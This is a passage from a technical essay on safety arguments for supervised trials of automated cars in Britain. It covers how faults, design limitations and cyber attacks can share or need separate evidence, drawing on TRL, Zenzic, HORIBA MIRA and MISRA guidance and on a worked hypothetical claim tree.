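A safeguard can also adjust to the situation. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested software that modifies commands when the car leaves its planned path, gets too close to an obstacle or receives unusual sensor data. The software does not need to identify the cause. In simulation, 34% of attacks on the commands and 11% of attacks on a sensor still led to a collision or took the car off the road. The attacks began at random times, as accidents might, so an attacker who chooses the moment may succeed more often.

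Another reply is that physical attacks on single cars are rare. They probably are, because someone has to prepare each one and risk being caught, but there are no reliable field rates. If the developer can show that attacks are rare enough, the supervisor's miss rate for them no longer matters. In the invented example, even if the supervisor missed every attack instead of half, attacks would add 0.01 harmful events per 1,000 hours to the 0.06 from other sources. One argument could then cover all three sources if the total remained acceptable. But showing that attacks are rare requires a cybersecurity assessment, which must also rule out remote attacks on many cars at once. The developer would still need separate evidence about attacks, though perhaps not a separate miss rate.

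Natural conditions can also produce the same worst case. Of Chen and colleagues' 120 runs without any added error, 12 ended in an accident, and ten of these were among the 20 runs in which the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. A developer who deals with that scenario also makes it less useful to an attacker. If supervisors did equally well in easy and hard moments, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing the moment. A developer could get closer to this by keeping the car off icy roads and out of dense traffic. Alternatively, the developer could use the worst miss rate for every source, but in the example of the wet bend, this would overstate the harm from failed cameras by a factor of 23. Neither approach deals with an attack on many cars at once.

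The reply works best for a small trial. If a company tests five cars, a shared weakness can affect at most five, and the company can call them all back by radio. It can also lock them up at night, check their software before each drive and disconnect remote access while they are on the road. A trial may still attract attackers, because its cars are conspicuous and may have extra connections for the engineers. If security specialists confirm that these measures leave only rare attacks on single cars, the developer can reasonably use one argument for faults, design limitations and attacks during the trial. That conclusion no longer holds once the company sells thousands of the same car, owners park them on the street and the cars receive software updates over the air.

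## Which parts of the argument can be shared and which need separate evidence

Even a small trial that uses one argument for faults, design limitations and attacks needs some separate evidence. At a minimum, it needs security specialists to confirm that attacks will be rare. Other evidence needs collecting only once because it applies to all three. For example, a track test of how quickly a driver can stop a drift is useful whether a fault, a design limitation or an attack causes the drift.

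### Two London trials

FiveAI, a British developer, tested automated Ford Mondeos on a route of about 11 kilometres between Croydon and Bromley, with a 30 mph speed limit throughout. *StreetWise* (2019), the public version of the safety case by the transport research company TRL, describes the safety driver as "the primary mitigation" for the risks of automated operation. The driver could switch off the automation in several ways. An engineer in the front passenger seat monitored the system's health and told the driver to take over if there was a problem.

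These safeguards apply to every source of unsafe outputs, but TRL also reports work on individual sources. It covers functional safety analysis with the rest of the risk management and gives cyber security its own heading under compliance. Much of the work on design limitations was probably testing, because FiveAI staged road scenarios at a proving ground before it added any new feature on public roads.

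The second case, TRL's *Smart Mobility Living Lab Shared Research Programme* (2019), covers a converted Nissan minibus on a route of less than a mile in Greenwich, with a speed limit of 5 mph. StreetDrone, which supplied the driving software, assessed the risk of sabotage by people with physical or remote access to the vehicle. Its software engineer sat behind the safety driver and watched for cyber threats as well as malfunctions. TRL lists a data or cyber security breach among the key risks for this trial, but not for FiveAI's trial.

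StreetDrone's driver was much better placed to correct errors. A driver who responds in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 2.6 metres at 5 mph, but needs 26 metres at 30 mph. The safety case with the stronger shared safeguard therefore discusses attacks at greater length. This may reflect a real difference between the vehicles, or only a difference in what TRL chose to publish.

Both documents are abridged, and neither contains test results for the drivers or the overrides. A reader can't tell how FiveAI's drivers could override the system, how quickly they took over, or whether anyone checked that an attack could not disable the overrides. The full safety cases may include this information, but the public versions only show how the two trials organised their arguments, which isn't enough to judge whether those arguments were sound. Both documents also predate PAS 1881's requirements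 for override controls.

### Where published guidance divides the argument

Zenzic's guidance for reviewers comes closest to a single argument for faults, design limitations and attacks. In its example, the claim that a trial is safe rests on separate modules for operational safety, system safety and security, and the system safety module covers both faults and design limitations. With a safety driver on board, the modules need very different amounts of evidence. Zenzic considers an error tolerable if the safety driver can correct it consistently and safely, whether a fault, a design limitation or a security problem triggered it. The security evidence can then be fairly brief, and the system safety evidence need only cover the override.

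Zenzic makes an exception for attacks that could compromise the override, and also notes that a safety driver will not perceive some attacks. Addressing this exception requires a large part of a full security analysis, because specialists have to trace the possible attack paths through the car to show that no attack can reach the override. A button that physically breaks the circuit between the driving software and the actuators could make this easier, although Zenzic warns that it may not suit every design.

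Another approach divides the argument by what can go wrong between the driver and the software. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) extends STPA, a method that first lists unsafe commands and then their causes. For each driving task, such as keeping in lane or avoiding obstacles, the analyst records who performs it, who monitors it and who keeps the car safe in the meantime. This can expose conflicts, such as the software holding the car in the middle of its lane while the driver tries to steer round something that has fallen off the vehicle in front.

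The main claim in Monkhouse's argument pattern is that shared control does not lead to accidents. Three claims support it: the analysis has found every relevant unsafe command and the scenarios that could cause it, safety requirements deal with them, and tests show that the feature behaves safely. There are four types of scenario: the control or feedback is wrong, the car carries out a correct command wrongly, the driver or software misjudges an event, or one of them chooses the wrong action.

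A broken sensor and an attacker could both cause the same false feedback, so they would belong to the same type of scenario. The pattern therefore has no separate branch for each source. It treats the human as one of two controllers that can both make mistakes, rather than as a common safeguard. This suits supervised driving well, because the analyst has to examine the driver's readiness instead of assuming it. Monkhouse intends the pattern as one part of a larger safety case, and the other parts could cover how often each source occurs and how secure the car is.

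Evidence that the pattern works in practice is limited. Monkhouse applied it to an automated lane-keeping system at Level 3, but without test results. An engineer at Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, found the overall structure representative but thought it somewhat artificial to separate requirements about shared control from the rest, since teams usually handle them together. Dividing the argument into faults, design limitations and attacks could draw the same criticism. Teams should not repeat the same track test just to give each of the three branches its own evidence.

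*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) is by MISRA, a consortium of vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, consultancies and academics. It concerns Levels 4 and 5 and divides the argument into one claim for the driver and passengers, one for the roads and supporting services, and one for the vehicle. The driver, if there is one, may cause harm as well as prevent it. The document lists ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 together as examples of "appropriate measures", so engineers separate faults, design limitations and attacks only when they apply these standards.

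MISRA warns that the top claim can be false even if all three supporting claims are true, for instance because one party relies on a wrong assumption about another. In a supervised trial, the software team might assume the driver will brake at every red light, while the people who train the drivers assume the software will sound a warning if it misses one. The car could then run a red light even if each team has good evidence for its own claim.

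MISRA lists ISO/TS 5083 among the new guidance for fully automated vehicles. This technical specification, still under development in April 2024, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. As SAE defines it, the term "automated driving systems" in the title includes a prototype robotaxi but not a Level 2 car. MISRA does not describe how the specification divides faults, design limitations and attacks, or what role it gives a supervisor.

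One requirement can also cover several sources of hazard but need different tests for them. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), an engineering consultancy's report for the Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, treats functional safety, safety of the intended functionality and cybersecurity as separate disciplines. But it recommends that any vehicle using wireless data must remain safe if that data is lost or corrupted, whether accidentally or maliciously. An engineer can test for accidental loss by unplugging the aerial, but testing for malicious interference requires someone who can forge convincing messages.

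### A claim tree for a 30 mph prototype

In a hypothetical example, a developer has converted a production car into a Level 4 prototype that drives itself along a fixed route in a British town while a safety driver keeps both hands on the wheel. The main claim in a possible claim tree, with invented figures, is that unsafe outputs pose no unreasonable risk on the stated route at up to 30 mph while a trained safety driver supervises.

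Three supporting claims cover all the sources together:

| Shared claim | Example of evidence | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output limits:** if the driver's correction takes effect within 1 second, a wrong or missing steering command does not take the car out of its lane | Track tests of the strongest permitted command, and of steering that stops, in the tightest permitted bend | The car crosses the line, or a stronger command gets through |
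| **Readiness:** the driver starts the right response within 0.9 seconds | Unannounced failures on a track, late in an uneventful shift | A driver sees the drift and waits for the software to correct it |
| **Override:** the response takes effect within another 0.1 seconds | Analysis of how each component could fail, and tests with injected faults | The software keeps steering after the driver has pressed the brake |

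The output limit has to allow for bends. If a bend to the left needs a sideways acceleration of 0.45 m/s² and the software commands 0.45 m/s² to the right, the car accelerates away from its intended path at 0.9 m/s². After one second, it is 0.45 metres off course. Even if the driver then steers back equally hard, it ends up 0.9 metres off, which is all the room it has on either side in a 3.65-metre lane.

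The developer therefore sets the limit at 0.45 m/s². At 30 mph, the car can steer itself only round bends with a radius of at least 400 metres. It must slow down for tighter bends, for example to 20 mph for a radius of about 180 metres. The safety driver steers by hand at junctions. Even these severe restrictions leave no margin. If track tests show that corrections take effect after 1.5 seconds instead of 1, the car could end up 2 metres off course, and the developer would have to lower the limit further.

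A limit cannot make the car brake, but the developer can give the safety driver more time to notice that braking is missing. If the software normally brakes for a stationary car at 2 m/s², it starts 45 metres away. A driver who needs one second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² has to decide to brake by 26 metres, which leaves 1.4 seconds to notice that the car has not slowed down. If the software normally brakes at 3 m/s², it starts at 30 metres and the driver has only 0.3 seconds. The gentler setting helps whether the software has overlooked the obstacle, a fault has blocked its braking command or an attacker has hidden the obstacle from it.

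The other claims need separate evidence for each source:

| Source | Claim | Example of evidence | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limitations | Unsafe outputs occur no more than once in 20 hours | Takeovers on the route, replayed in simulation | A higher rate on wet evenings |
| Design limitations | Their triggers do not also slow the driver | Staged drifts with low sun ahead | Drivers respond later when dazzled |
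| Design limitations | The developer would notice a change within a week | A weekly count of takeovers and missed objects, by place and weather | Recorded video shows missed objects that the count left out |
| Faults | Unsafe outputs occur no more than once in 1,000 hours | Component failure rates, code reviews and fault logs | Two control units fail in the first month |
| Faults | No single fault causes a drift and blocks the override | Tests that cut the power and freeze commands | One fuse supplies the driving computer and the cancel switch |
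| Faults | The car detects a failed safeguard before the next drive | Self-tests at every start | The car starts normally after engineers disconnect the brake switch |
| Attacks | Attacks are too difficult to add much risk during the trial | An independent attempt to break in | The testers send a steering command through the data link |
| Attacks | An intruder cannot alter the gate, the override or the driver's display | Attempts to defeat each of them | The display shows manual control while the software steers |
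| Attacks | The developer would notice an intrusion the same day | A staged intrusion, without warning to the staff | Nobody notices it |

A developer who follows Zenzic and relies on the driver still needs the claims about frequency. The harm from each source depends on how often it produces an unsafe output as well as on the driver's miss rate, and a small trial can't show that the miss rate is very low.

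Suppose the developer has ten safety drivers and stages only three unannounced failures for each, because drivers would soon expect more. If the drivers correct all 30, the developer can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about one in ten. At the rates in the table, they could miss an unsafe output from a design limitation as often as once in 200 hours, and one from a fault as often as once in 10,000 hours. In a 400-hour trial, that could mean two uncorrected unsafe outputs from design limitations, but only a 4% chance of one from a fault. The same 30 tests might be enough for faults and far too few for design limitations. Before going on the road, the developer would have to test more drivers, choose an easier route or improve the software.

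Counting only driver takeovers would miss early signs of trouble. HORIBA MIRA suggests that a vehicle's failure to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into its path should be recorded as a near miss. Such failures are more common than dangerous ones, so a rise in them should show up sooner. However, they provide little warning of an attack, because an attacker might do nothing unusual beforehand.

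### Changes that reopen the case

Zenzic expects trial organisations to assess how every proposed change would affect safety, and to obtain approval before making any change that affects it. A claim tree lets the developer decide which evidence to renew after a change instead of starting again each time.

After a software update, the claims about how often design limitations and faults produce unsafe outputs need new evidence. TRL reports that FiveAI checked each update in simulation and against replays of real drives before testing it on a track. An assessor and the insurer also had to approve changes to the driving system before the changed system went on public roads. Earlier test results for the output limits and override can be reused if the update does not change the gate or its connections.

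The claim that drivers are ready to intervene may not carry over to another version of the system, since drivers can become less attentive as failures become rarer. A version that brakes later to save time also leaves drivers less time to notice that it has missed an obstacle.

**A new route** mainly requires re-examining the claims about design limitations, because the road markings may be fainter, the sun may be lower or there may be more cyclists. Zenzic notes that a system safety case can serve several trials within the same operational design domain, but an operational safety case is specific to a place and time. HORIBA MIRA is stricter about vehicles in commercial service. It would not let an operator test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then use it in Milton Keynes.

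A shared claim can also be false on a new route. If the lane narrows from 3.65 to 3 metres, the car has less than 0.6 metres to spare on each side, and a correction has to take effect within 0.8 seconds. In a similar example from Zenzic, proving-ground tests showed that a road was too narrow for the driver to always correct a steering error before the car met oncoming traffic. The company would have to avoid that stretch, have the safety driver steer through it by hand, or keep oncoming vehicles away. Security specialists should also check where the cars will be parked overnight.

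**A connected feature** requires the developer to re-examine the claims about attacks, and can weaken all three shared claims. Suppose traffic lights start sending their colour to the car by radio. A forged green signal could take the car through a red light at a steady 30 mph, which is within every output limit. The safety driver would see the red light but might trust the radio signal more than the camera. If the radio shares a network with the override, an intruder might reach both. The developer needs to test lost, delayed and forged signals, and check whether drivers still brake for a red light when the display shows green. HORIBA MIRA advises caution about letting remote inputs control a vehicle's motion directly.

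Moving to customer drivers completely invalidates the readiness evidence. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) points out that the usual idea of controllability assumes a driver who is in the control loop and always aware of the situation. Automation weakens that assumption, most of all for customers, who also have no engineer beside them to report a problem with the system.

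Several other claims also no longer hold, because customers will take the car onto roads that the company never tested and won't report every odd movement. The claims about attacks relied on a small and closely guarded fleet, so they need new evidence. Override tests on the same hardware remain useful, as long as they cover people with less strength or a different seating position. The limit of 0.45 m/s² still works physically, but it depends on a correction within one second, which few customers with their hands off the wheel would manage.

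Without a supervisor, the safety case loses its readiness and override claims. The miss rate becomes 100%, so a car with one unsafe output from design limitations every 20 hours would cause harm every 20 hours. Faults, design limitations and attacks each need a separate argument that the unsafe outputs they cause are rare enough or that the car can handle them itself. Zenzic advises keeping the safety driver until tests have verified the system's performance in the full range of scenarios for its operational design domain. Even then, missing test scenarios could hide a flaw. Zenzic also expects far more detailed security evidence once a trial can't rely on human oversight.

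A developer can reopen the case in small steps. Loba, Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes*, describe a process with five stages for four newly built research vehicles:

1. manual driving on test sites at up to about 5 km/h
2. other manual driving on test sites
3. tests of automated functions with safety drivers as the fallback
4. rehearsals of the demonstration without guests
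5. the public demonstration

Each stage needed its own documents and a committee's approval, and a certification agency reviewed the safety work. In May 2023, the vehicles drove driverless in front of the public, and three of them carried passengers. This was on a test track, so the example supports the step-by-step method but is not evidence that a similar vehicle could safely drive through a town without a driver.

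### Why the cause matters after an incident

The safety driver does not need to know why the car is drifting toward the van before steering it back into its lane. The company needs to know the cause afterward to decide what to repair and which other cars to stop. If worn paint misled the software, the company can avoid that road until it has retrained the network. If the camera failed, it can replace the part and check other cars with cameras from the same batch. If somebody altered the camera's data, it should take the whole fleet off the road, preserve the evidence and close the route the intruder used.

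The wrong remedy may appear to work. A mechanic who replaces the camera after an attack will probably see no drift on the next test drive, because the attacker is waiting for another opportunity. Engineers who retrain the network after an intermittent camera fault may also see no drift for a week and wrongly conclude that retraining fixed the problem.

The severity of an incident is therefore a poor guide to how many cars to stop. In Zenzic's example classification, a return of control to the safety driver counts as moderate and pauses the trial, a near miss with the potential for harm is substantial, and a collision is severe. A small drift that the driver corrected easily would rank as moderate even if an intruder had caused it and could do the same to every car in the fleet. Zenzic does count a security breach as an incident, and FiveAI's plan allowed the company to ground its whole fleet,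 depending on the type of incident. A developer could rate each incident twice, once for what happened and once for what could then happen to the other cars.

Investigators can identify the cause only if the car has kept the right data. The driver can't tell in advance which takeovers will matter, so the car should save the same record after each one: the camera images, the commands before and after the gate, the driver's use of the wheel and pedals, the network messages and the software version. It should also store a copy where an intruder in the car's network cannot change it.

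The causes of some drifts will remain unknown. If the company classifies them all as design limitations because most drifts are, it will undercount faults and may overlook an attack. It would be safer to count unexplained drifts separately and keep the affected car off the road until engineers have at least ruled out a fault in the override and tampering with the gate.
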